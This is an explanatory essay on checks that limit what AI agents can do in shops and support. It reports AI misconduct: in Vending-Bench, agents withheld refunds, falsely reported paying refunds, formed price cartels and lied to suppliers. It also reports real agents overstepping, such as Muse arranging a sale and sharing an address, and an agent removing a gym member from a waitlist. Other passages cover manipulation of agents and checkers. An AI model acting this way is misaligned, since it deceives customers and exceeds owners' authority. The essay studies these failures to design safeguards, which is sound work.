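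In another test, the second model had no checklist. When it could see the customer's and agent's messages, the agent succeeded in 26% of runs on tasks that needed a change. When it couldn't see them, the agent succeeded in none of the 104 runs, because the second model could no longer tell whether the customer had agreed to anything.

### Guidance over the whole workflow

PolicyGuard acts only when the agent tries to change something, which may be too late. If a support agent has told the customer to reset a device before diagnosing the fault, blocking a later tool call doesn't undo the reset. PolicyGuide turns the policy into a map of steps and branches. Each time the customer writes, a second model finds the agent's place on the map and sends the agent the next required step.

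With GPT-5.4, the share of airline tasks passed in all four runs rose from 46% without a check to 62% with one. In telecom, where the order of steps matters most, it rose from 19% to 61%. In retail, it rose from 59.6% to 61.4%, a gain that could easily be chance.

I would be careful with the telecom figure. GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 38% of runs without guidance in this experiment, while agents on the public leaderboard had already passed 98% on those tasks. The two set-ups clearly differed, and an agent that starts near 98% has little room to improve.

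The telecom runs also give the most direct measure of corrupt success. Two authors separately wrote rules for the correct order of steps, then reconciled their versions. Without a check, 17.5% of runs had both the right outcome and every required step, compared with 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. Checking only the changes therefore did not get agents to complete the earlier steps more often.

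Giving the map to the agent itself, with no second model, lowered the score on a subset of 40 retail tasks from 57.5% to 35%. With both the second model and the map, the score was 72.5%.

PolicyGuide's instructions call for blocking every unauthorized change, but the software in the experiment blocked only the first unauthorized call after each customer message. An agent that ignored the advice and immediately repeated the call could get through. The software also let calls through if the second model failed. A shop that used this version for refunds would still need an admission layer behind it.

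### Wrong blocks, delay and cost

Kang and colleagues counted the calls each check blocked in the airline tasks. A block is usually right in the refusal tasks but may be wrong in tasks that require a change.

| Agent | Check | Calls stopped in refusal tasks | Calls stopped in tasks that require a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | ToolGuard | 12 of 15 | 161 of 219 (74%) |
| GPT-5.4 | PolicyGuard | 14 of 14 | 95 of 233 (41%) |
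| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 2 of 3 | 203 of 258 (79%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 3 of 4 | 93 of 255 (36%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 5 of 16 | 150 of 202 (74%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 18 of 19 | 164 of 296 (55%) |

The last column overstates the mistakes, because an agent may propose a permitted change before asking the customer to confirm it. Blocking the change is then correct, and the agent can try again. But some blocks were plainly wrong. In one task, PolicyGuard rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the customer's reply wasn't just the word "yes". The agent passed that task in all four runs without a check, but only once with the check.

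PolicyGuard failed to block two calls in the refusal tasks. In one, it accepted the agent's false claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference. In the other, it approved a call involving a flight that didn't exist. The airline's software rejected both calls, so neither did any harm. Ordinary code is better than a model at comparing a balance with a price, so there is no reason to leave that check to a model.

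The next table shows the benefits and drawbacks of each check. The figures for PCAS are averages over three models, and the others are for GPT-5.4. The two sets of figures come from tests with different simulated customers, so results can be compared fairly only within a row.

| Check | Airline tasks passed in all four runs | Retail tasks passed in all four runs | Added cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
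| ToolGuard | 46% → 52% | Not tested | 0.4 cents |
| PCAS | 58% → 67% | 72% → 75% | 0.9 cents (airline) |
| PolicyGuard | 46% → 58% | 60% → 61% | 1.1 cents (airline) |
| PolicyGuide | 46% → 62% | 60% → 61% | About 40 cents |

PCAS takes less than a thousandth of a second to make a decision. The average airline conversation still grew from 67 to 71 seconds, partly because agents had to recover from blocks. PolicyGuard typically took about eight seconds to pass a GPT-5.4 call. The average conversation grew from 32 to 45 seconds with GPT-5.4 and from 68 to 112 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using a smaller model as the checker cut GPT-5.4's average to 33 seconds, but the score dropped from 58% to 52%, the same as ToolGuard's.

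For a $60 refund, a wait of eight seconds and a cost of one cent hardly matter. A check that costs forty cents would cost a shop with 200 refund conversations a day $80 a day, a tenth of what it would pay an employee to review each one at $4. For any of these checks, wrong blocks are likely to be a bigger problem than the price, because each one wastes an honest customer's time.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgment

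People who favour fixed rules want a predictable check that they can test in full, as Anderson did. Kang and colleagues reply that much of a real policy concerns what people said to each other, and that code cannot recover facts it is never given.

They prove this with a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a call is allowed, given the conversation before it. A check that sees only the call has to give one estimate for all identical calls, and its average squared error can't fall below

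E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | call)].

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the check read the full conversation. The second is the uncertainty added by not reading it. Suppose only half of all "refund order 4418, $60" calls follow a clear yes. Then *p* is either 1 or 0, so the first term is 0, the second is 0.25, and the check can do no better than guess without the conversation.

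The proof is sound, but it applies to fewer rules than the paper suggests. The paper classifies 29 of the airline's 43 requirements as ones that cannot be enforced by a check limited to the call itself. By the paper's own labels, ten of those 29 need only a record, such as a passenger's membership level or whether a flight has already left, which ordinary code can look up, as ToolGuard does. The other 19, or 44% of all 43, depend on the conversation.

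A shop can reduce that number further by replacing statements in the conversation with stored records. If Ben has to press a button marked "Refund $60 to my card", the shop's program can store his choice, and a fixed rule can check it without interpreting a sentence. Some conditions will be hard to check this way, such as whether the agent explained the alternatives fairly.

For those, the shop needs to know how well models detect violations. In *COMPLIBENCH*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a test with known answers. They gave simulated agents altered instructions, for example with a required step removed, so they knew which messages broke the original rules. They kept only alterations that another model had failed to detect, which makes the test harder than everyday work. The test contains 318 conversations about airlines, healthcare and insurance, with an average of 3.7 violations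 in each.

| Judge | Violations detected | Conversations judged correctly throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 87–89% | 39–51% |
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 11–18% |

The ranges cover the three subjects. The results in the right-hand column are better than they look, because a judge also had to name the rule that governed each message, and GPT-5's most common mistake was naming the wrong one. After training on 1,400 examples, the Qwen model detected more violations than GPT-5, and it is small enough for a company to run itself.

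As the judge, GPT-5 sometimes rejected messages that followed the rules because they lacked exact wording that no rule required. It also accepted messages that came close to following the rules but broke them, such as when an agent kept talking instead of transferring the customer to a person as the rule required. A shop therefore can't correct the judge just by telling it to be stricter.

Customers can also influence a judge that reads their messages. With PolicyGuard, GPT-5.4 passed 24 refusal tasks in all four runs, but this fell to 21 when simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request. Without PolicyGuard, it passed 18 in both cases, so the check still helped. A fixed rule that looks for the approval in the shop's records would not have been affected by the claim.

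Using both code and a model is probably better. Code should check everything that a record can settle, and its denials should be final. A model can then examine the remaining questions and stop further actions. Kang and colleagues also suggest combining their check with fixed rules and human review, but none of these experiments tested the combination.

When the model blocks a call, the agent should go back and fix the missing step. If the model blocks the call again, the admission layer should hold it for an employee. Suppose a shop handles 200 refunds a day, of which ten are wrong, and the model sends nine of the wrong ones and 5% of the good ones to the employee's queue. The queue then holds about 18 refunds, half of them wrong. If each review costs $4 and employees catch 80% of the wrong refunds they see, a review pays for itself on refunds above about $10, compared with $100 when employees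 review everything. If the model sent 40% of the good refunds to the queue, the queue would hold 85 refunds and the break-even would rise to about $47. Before relying on the check, a shop can measure how often the model stops good refunds by running it on past refunds and having an employee review the ones it would have stopped.

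## Shops run by AI agents, simulated and real

Agents in τ-bench each handle one conversation, but an agent that runs a shop for weeks also has to keep its own rules, remember what it paid for stock and deal with returning customers. The best-documented shop of this kind began in 2025 as a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, supplied the software and restocked the shelves.

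### The first month of Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month under the nickname Claudius. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit.

The shop lost money. Customers talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and other customers then cited those codes to bring down prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube, a heavy novelty item that one employee had requested as a joke. When more people wanted cubes, Claudius quoted prices without checking the cost and sold the cubes at a loss. The cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a while, Claudius also told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up.

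An employee asked why Claudius offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The discount would lose money on almost every sale of an item with a 20% margin. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The announcement changed nothing outside the agent, so the checkout would still accept any price Claudius entered.

### New tools and an AI manager

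Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (December 2025), covers a longer second phase with newer models and machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius now had a customer database, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. Its inventory list always showed what it had paid for each item. Claudius still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so every purchase involved a person. Anthropic doesn't describe a similar human step for discounts or refunds.

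Claudius had a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. The manager set sales targets and announced that it had to approve every financial decision and that no price could have a margin under 50%. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved.

Cash also denied more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Meanwhile, the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash.

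Replacing discounts with refunds can leave a shop worse off. Suppose every item sells for $20, and the shop used to give ten 20% discounts and one full refund a week. It gave up $40 + $20 = $60 in revenue. With two discounts and three refunds, it gives up $8 + $60 = $68. Anthropic didn't publish the dollar amounts, so the real total could have risen or fallen. A shop can avoid the problem by counting discounts, refunds, credits and free items toward a single total for each customer, so that an agent can't get around a limit on one by using another.

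### Why the manager was a weak check

Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. It suspects that training the models to be helpful made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Cash would usually find the same requests reasonable as Claudius did. Cash would have refused only about 22% of the bad requests if half of all requests were bad and every refusal was correct.

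One proposed contract is a clearer example of the shared blind spot. An engineer asked to lock in a price for a large amount of onions in January. Cash praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents, under which one side would pay the other the difference if the market price moved. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and Cash cancelled the plan. An admission layer that denies every type of action not explicitly listed would have stopped the contract, even without a rule about onion futures.

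A reviewer can still help when it uses the same model as the agent. In the airline tests by Kang and colleagues, adding a second copy of GPT-5.4 as a reviewer gave better results than the agent alone, but that copy's only job was to check calls against the policy. Cash also had revenue targets to meet, and it sometimes chatted with Claudius all night about "eternal transcendence". Separation of duties requires a reviewer who judges independently, and Cash had much the same goals as the agent it was reviewing.

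### What seemed to help

Anthropic counts required procedures among its most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second phase, Anthropic instructed it to check both with its research tools before answering. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

Showing the purchase cost probably helped for a similar reason. An agent that has to remember what a cube cost may forget or guess, but one that sees the cost beside the price can spot a loss before making the sale. Both changes supplied facts at the moment of decision, as an authority check does, but Claudius could still ignore them.

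By the end of the phase, weeks with a loss had mostly disappeared. Project Vend was an observational study with no control group, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Over the same months, Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools, and added a separate agent for custom merchandise. Customers' behavior changed too, because staff got tired of haggling. Anthropic had machines in several offices, so it could have switched on the cost display in one office first and compared the results.

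The staff were unusual customers because many of them tried to trick Claudius for fun. This is useful for finding weaknesses, but it makes the failure rate a poor guide to an ordinary shop. However, a professional fraudster would be more persistent than the staff, who had little to gain beyond a free snack.

### An election nobody verified

Anthropic let staff vote on a name for the manager. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague told Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for it. Claudius accepted the claim. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius apparently confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced that Mihir was now the chief executive. The people running the project had to give the job back to Cash.

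Claudius treated a statement in a chat as a count of votes, and it acted as though a vote on a name could decide who had authority over the shop. Counting the votes correctly would have fixed only the first mistake. If the admission layer takes the list of managers from a record that only the owner can change, the announcement has no effect, and a request that Mihir approves still fails.

Claudius also tried to hire someone, which it had no authority to do. After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, it offered that employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It withdrew the offer when another employee objected.

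### The Wall Street Journal trial

As staff lost interest in tricking Claudius, Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and the business went bankrupt.

Anthropic had added no special defences against manipulation in either phase, so the trial tested how well a model protects a shop by judgment alone. Because the reporters were trying to empty the machine, the trial doesn't show how fast ordinary customers would empty it. But a price floor in the checkout program would have blocked every sale at zero, regardless of what the reporters told the model.

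### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop for the general public on Union Street in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to an agent called Luna, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report. Luna's mission was to make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first and on Claude Fable 5 by July.

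Luna handled hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). It also had access to the shop's bank account, bookkeeping and security cameras. Employees stocked the shelves and opened the doors. Customers had to pick up a telephone and tell Luna what they were buying.

Luna's early mistakes were mostly about stock and staffing. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom and then listed them for sale. It also kept ordering candles, and its scheduling errors closed the shop for three days. With a record of why the shop bought each item, the admission layer could have rejected the seat cover listing.

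Luna's prices were often high, unlike Claudius's. A mug cost $28 and a handful of pistachios $14. etailment, a German trade site, reports that Luna charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that regularly sells for $25. A rule that held any price more than 10% above the regular price would have held this one, because the limit for the book would have been $27.50. Whether to hold such prices is a business decision, since a shop may charge more than the regular price if customers will pay it.

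Luna still agreed to give a customer a free sweatshirt in return for a promised YouTube video about the shop, but refused when a reporter tried the same approach for a candle, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. With a written rule on promotional gifts, Luna would have given both people the same answer.

By late April the shop had lost $13,000. Luna estimated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. In September, after about five months, revenue totaled roughly $20,000, or about $130 a day, and a little over $60,000 of the original budget remained.

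The shop's true loss is probably larger than the fall in its budget. If it started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and had $60,000 left, it spent about $60,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500 and the AI model cost about $20,000. That would leave only $2,500 for wages, stock and decoration, so Andon Labs must have paid some costs separately. A small shop with odd stock and no price tags could also lose money under a human manager, and there was no similar shop nearby for comparison.

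### When people stepped in at Andon Market

Accounts differ on how much Luna decided alone. *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote for the shop's blog, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no person approved first. The post is weak evidence, since an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. An SFGate reporter who visited in September wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. Both accounts could be accurate if Luna bought stock freely and people reviewed decisions about staff.

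The best-documented intervention concerned an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy when the shop opened and then lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months but took no contractual action. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the policy and assess the employee. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. The lab had made itself the legal employer of everyone in the shop so that no one's income would depend on Luna alone.

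The lapse resembles Claudius's return to discount codes. In both shops, a rule existed only in the agent's notes or past messages, and the agent stopped applying it. An agent could also stop applying a refund policy kept this way. An admission layer reads the rule for each request, so the check doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

Andon Labs has a monitor, separate from Luna, that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when it breaks a rule, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Staff can then intervene over Slack. An alert limits the damage from a slow problem like bad scheduling, but a payment may have gone through before anyone reads the alert. Staff also had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour rules.

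More evidence of this kind may come from Pion, the platform Andon Labs uses for its own AI-run businesses. In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for other people who want to try running theirs on it.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation that can test every model on the same task. The agent starts with $500, runs a vending machine for a simulated year and deals with simulated suppliers and customers. Its score is the money it has at the end. In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at one location and can email each other.

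In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $8,017.59, beating the previous record of $5,478.16 by Gemini 3 Pro. It offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay, according to Inc. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model also told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't. In its review of the year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars, according to Andon Labs' post as quoted by Claude World.

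The simulation's scoring rewards not paying refunds, because the agent keeps the money in its final balance and nothing is deducted for what it still owes. Subtracting unpaid refunds from the score would remove the reward. Refunds weren't the main reason for the record, though, since even $900 of them would explain only about a third of the lead over Gemini. Lying to suppliers may have helped more. Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut from one supplier by falsely promising loyalty.

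Agents can also earn more by agreeing on prices. Suppose two machines sell the same drink, which costs $1 a can. Competition brings the price down to $1.50, and each machine sells 50 cans for a profit of $25. If both charge $2.50 and each sells 40 cans, each makes $60. An agent that promises to charge $2.50 and then charges $2.40 might take all 80 sales and make $112. Agents in the Arena have both agreed on prices and broken those agreements.

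| Model | Price agreements with rivals | Other conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Recruited all three rivals into a cartel | Withheld refunds, lied to suppliers | Record for a single machine |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Joined some, but fewer than earlier models | Andon Labs initially found none of the earlier deception | Earned less than earlier models |
| GPT-5.5 (June) | Never accepted one | "Basically clean", according to a co-founder | Won the Arena round |
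| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Proposed every agreement in five Arena runs | Invented a rival quote to bargain with a supplier | Finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Suggested a minimum price, then undercut it | | Finished behind Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Took part in price coordination | Invented supplier bids | Arena record of $11,182 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) presents Opus 4.8 as better behaved but less successful, which suggests that honesty costs money. GPT-5.5 is a counterexample because it won its Arena round just by charging less, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Newer models have been released since the July results, which come from Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

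Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With samples this small, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of its emails that dealt with coordination was more than double that of Opus 4.8, so email volume doesn't fully explain the gap.

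### Whether a simulated cartel predicts a real one

Fable 5 often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, and it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. An agent told to finish with as much money as possible in what looks like a game may treat lying as part of the game. The profit goal may therefore lead to behaviour that the same model would avoid in a real shop.

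Andon Labs sees reasons to worry even though the shop was simulated. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It also refused to commit insurance fraud when the researchers tried to make it. If it had thought that nothing in a simulation mattered, it should have been willing to commit the fraud too. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids easily detected misconduct more than seriously harmful misconduct, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

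Luna was lenient with an employee in a real shop while running on Fable 5, the same model that formed cartels in simulation. In July, the employee warned of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, which Luna recorded as "no issue". The two situations differ in too many ways to tell whether the simulation led the model to act ruthlessly or the friendly chat led it to be lenient. Repeating the Arena runs with an explicit ban on price agreements would at least show whether the models obey a clear rule when breaking it is profitable.

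### Too generous or too ruthless

An agent can harm the shop by giving customers too much, or harm customers and rivals to make the shop more money. Telling the agent to care more about profit may reduce the first problem and make the second worse. An authority check can limit both problems, but each requires different questions.

| What the agent did | Question that would have caught it | What the layer needs |
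|---|---|---|
| Sold cubes below cost | Do the pricing rules allow it? | Purchase cost and a price floor |
| Gave refunds in place of discounts | Do the records and the policy support it, and whose approval is needed? | Proof of a fault, one total for all concessions, and a person to approve exceptions |
| Named Mihir chief executive | Who is acting, and for whom? | A list of managers that only the owner can change |
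| Sent payments to an invented account | Do the records support it? | The shop's own account details |
| Agreed prices with a rival | Do the rules, including competition law, allow it? | Control over whom the agent may contact, and a record of what led to each price |
| Quoted a supplier bid that didn't exist | Do the records support it? | The bids the shop has received |
| Withheld a refund it owed | Do the records show a debt? | A search for missing payments |

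The last row needs more than a check on tool calls, because an agent that keeps a customer's money may propose nothing at all.

Suppose the headphone shop's agent promises Ben a $60 refund for his speaker but never makes the tool call to issue it. The shop could require the agent to open a refund case before promising a refund, and let only the refund program send the message that the money is on its way. Each night, another program could compare the open cases with the refund ledger and send an employee any case more than two days old with no matching refund.

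Messages to rivals are also hard to catch by checking names, because agents in the July Arena wrote to each other under pseudonyms. The shop could instead let its pricing agent email only suppliers on an approved list. That wouldn't stop a supplier from passing messages between competitors, so someone should still read a sample of the emails.

The nightly comparison wouldn't help Ben if the agent just told him his speaker didn't qualify, because no case would exist. The shop should give customers a way to reach a person without going through the agent, and have an employee check a sample of refused claims against the returns policy.

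## Incidents and court decisions

### The Instagram takeovers

In the spring of 2026, strangers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. People locked out of their accounts could ask the assistant to have a password reset link emailed to them. The attackers requested links for other people's accounts and gave email addresses they controlled. Meta's systems did not properly check that these addresses matched the ones on file, so the attackers received the links. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta blames a bug in "a separate code path" and maintains that the AI tool itself worked as intended.

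These requests went through without a check that the requester owned the account. Ownership is hard to check in account recovery because an admission layer usually identifies the requester from a login, and someone who is locked out cannot log in. The best remaining evidence is the contact address on file, and sending links only to that address would have stopped these requests. Owners who have also lost access to that address need an employee to check who they are, which is slower.

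The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives Meta's total as 20,225 people. In its letter, Meta calls the Nebraska figure of 37 an upper bound because some of those users may have reset their own passwords, and the total is presumably an upper bound for the same reason. But this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports "at least" 20,225, and The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach* uses both "up to" and "at least".

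Earlier coverage conflicts with Meta's account on other points. The main examples are Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*. Both draw on security researchers and the news site 404 Media.

| Point | Meta's notices | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 17 April | Telegram users discussed the weakness from March (Engadget) |
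| Accounts with two-factor login | Attackers could not log in | Attackers got past it (Engadget, The Decoder) |
| Fix | 31 May, the day Meta discovered the problem | Emergency fix on the evening of 29 May (The Decoder) |
| Cause | A missing email check in separate code | Attackers talked the assistant into misusing its powers (The Decoder) |

Meta counted only accounts without two-factor login, so its figure of 20,225 may be too low if the researchers' conflicting claim about two-factor login is right.

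The disagreement about the cause matters most for a shop. If the assistant was a confused deputy that attackers had to persuade, a more suspicious model might have refused some of them. But if the email check was missing, an ordinary request was enough to get a reset. A fixed check in the reset program would have worked in either case.

The attackers took over the Obama White House account, which then posted an AI-generated image. The Decoder reports that they also resold short usernames, including two worth a combined total of over $1 million. They could have read private messages, but Meta didn't know whether they had. Some account owners told 404 Media that they couldn't reach a human through the usual support channels.

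Meta switched off the assistant, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users log in again through a security check. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery tools on its other platforms. According to the Maine listing, Meta formally notified users on 19 June, 19 days after the discovery.

### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's Muse agent handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. According to Daily Pakistan (2026), Muse agreed to sell a keyboard for $10, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup without telling Robb. The buyer waited outside for about 20 minutes while Robb was away, and Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying that he was there.

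The story comes mainly from Robb, but *The Guardian* reviewed the messages and Meta examined the activity with him, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026).

The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that the seller, Robb, had granted the agent, Muse, an "always allow" permission. He had expected it to ask again before accepting an offer or giving out his address. Early reports that the sale took place without his consent are therefore only partly right. A Meta executive said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls", which can be true even though Robb never approved the sale.

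The permission covered sending messages, but a chat message can also accept an offer or reveal an address. Muse's software did not check which of these actions Robb had delegated. To do so, it would need separate permissions for answering questions, accepting offers and arranging visits, and it would need to identify which of these each message did.

According to Robb, Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer. Robb told Muse not to agree to any pickup without his confirmation, but that rule works only if Muse follows it. On another item, Muse had already suggested that he would take $100 less than his minimum, an error Meta acknowledged. A price floor enforced outside the agent could have caught that error.

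### The gym waiting list

An Australian known only as Andrew asked his AI agent to book gym classes. He was running OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer. The agent booked classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list, and the agent removed the person at the top of it.

Andrew is the only source for this account, which he gave to ABC News and other outlets repeated. He works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers sceptical, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. The Australian government's cybersecurity agency published a notice about the case (ASD, 2026), but it relies on ABC's report and so isn't independent confirmation. The reports also differ on the result. In the agent's message, as quoted by Information Age, Andrew moved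 from fourth to third, while in IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System* he took first place.

If the account is accurate, the gym's software didn't check that the person cancelling a booking was the one who had made it. The website showed members the booking limits, but the system behind it didn't enforce them. A buyer's agent can send requests directly to that kind of system, so checks built only into the website don't protect the seller.

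Andrew asked the agent to put the other member back, but it couldn't. The member would have had to rejoin at the end of the queue. The agent then wrote to the software supplier about the flaw. An approval step on Andrew's side might have stopped the removal, since he had only asked whether he could move up.

Nobody has reported criminal charges. According to IBTimes UK, the relevant Australian offences require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorized. Andrew may have learned of the removal only afterwards. Civil courts have faced the same difficulty in disputes over automated trades.

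### Moffatt v Air Canada

A business can owe a customer money because of information its system gave, even if the system made no payment itself. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could claim the cheaper bereavement fare after buying the ticket. Employees later refused the claim because the airline didn't allow late claims (Law360 Canada, *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*, 2024).

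Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won C$650.88 in damages. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. The Canadian law firm Lerners lists what Moffatt had to establish:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. The chatbot's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
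3. Air Canada made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt relied on it.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from the chatbot. The chatbot had linked to another page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another.

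The last two elements limit what a customer can recover. Suppose the headphone shop's agent tells Ben he has 60 days to return his $60 speaker, when the policy gives him 30. If Ben hears this on day 20 and waits until day 45, he loses a refund he could have had. If he first hears it on day 40, he has already missed the deadline, so the mistake costs him nothing. He would have to argue instead that the agent promised him a refund and the shop must keep that promise.

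Other courts don't have to follow the tribunal's decision about Air Canada's chatbot. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The chatbot only gave information and did not issue refunds.

### Actual and apparent authority

In agency law, a human agent has actual authority to act if the principal has said they may or has led them to believe so. The agent has apparent authority if something the principal said or did leads the other party, such as a customer, to reasonably believe that the agent may act. A limit the customer couldn't have known about restricts actual authority but not necessarily apparent authority.

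Suppose Ana asks for her $120 back and the support agent writes, "I've approved your full refund." The shop has limited the agent's refunds to $100, so the agent has no actual authority to approve this one. But the shop put the agent on its support page and told customers to ask it about refunds. Ana has no way to know about the limit, and $120 is what she paid, so it is probably reasonable for her to believe that the agent can approve the refund. That belief would not be reasonable if the refund were $12,000, or if she had admitted that the order was Ben's.

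An agent's statements about its own powers don't create apparent authority by themselves, because the customer's belief that the agent has authority must be traceable to the principal. But a shop that gives its agent the title "refunds manager" has itself given customers a reason for that belief. A notice beside the chat, such as "refunds over $100 need an employee's approval", makes it harder for a customer to rely on the agent's promise alone.

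Strictly, software can't be an agent in this legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. This may make the shop's position worse, because a business can sometimes argue that an employee acted without authority, but that argument is harder to make about an instrument. A court might then ask only whether a reasonable customer would have taken the message as the shop's own promise.

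Ana also has to show that the promise was enforceable. Courts in common-law countries generally don't enforce a promise if the other person gives nothing in return. However, the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which American states have adopted with variations, lets the parties to a sale of goods change their contract without giving each other anything new. Ana's case would be stronger if she returned the headphones because of the promise.

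The shop's admission layer can stop the $120 payment, but it can't retract a message telling the customer that a refund is coming. This is another reason to let only the refund program send that message.

### American rules on electronic agents

Nearly every American state has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). It defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond without a person reviewing it. Section 14 allows two such programs to form a contract even if no individual knew about it. New York hasn't adopted UETA, but the federal E-SIGN Act applies a similar rule to interstate commerce if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

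A shop can't avoid a sale just because no employee saw the order. Ordinary contract law still determines what the terms were and whether a mistake excuses either side.

UETA lets individuals cancel some transactions they entered into by mistake. If Ben types 11 instead of 1 and the shop's program gives him no chance to correct it, he can cancel the order, provided he tells the shop promptly, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and has not used them. A confirmation screen removes this right because it gives him the chance to correct the number.

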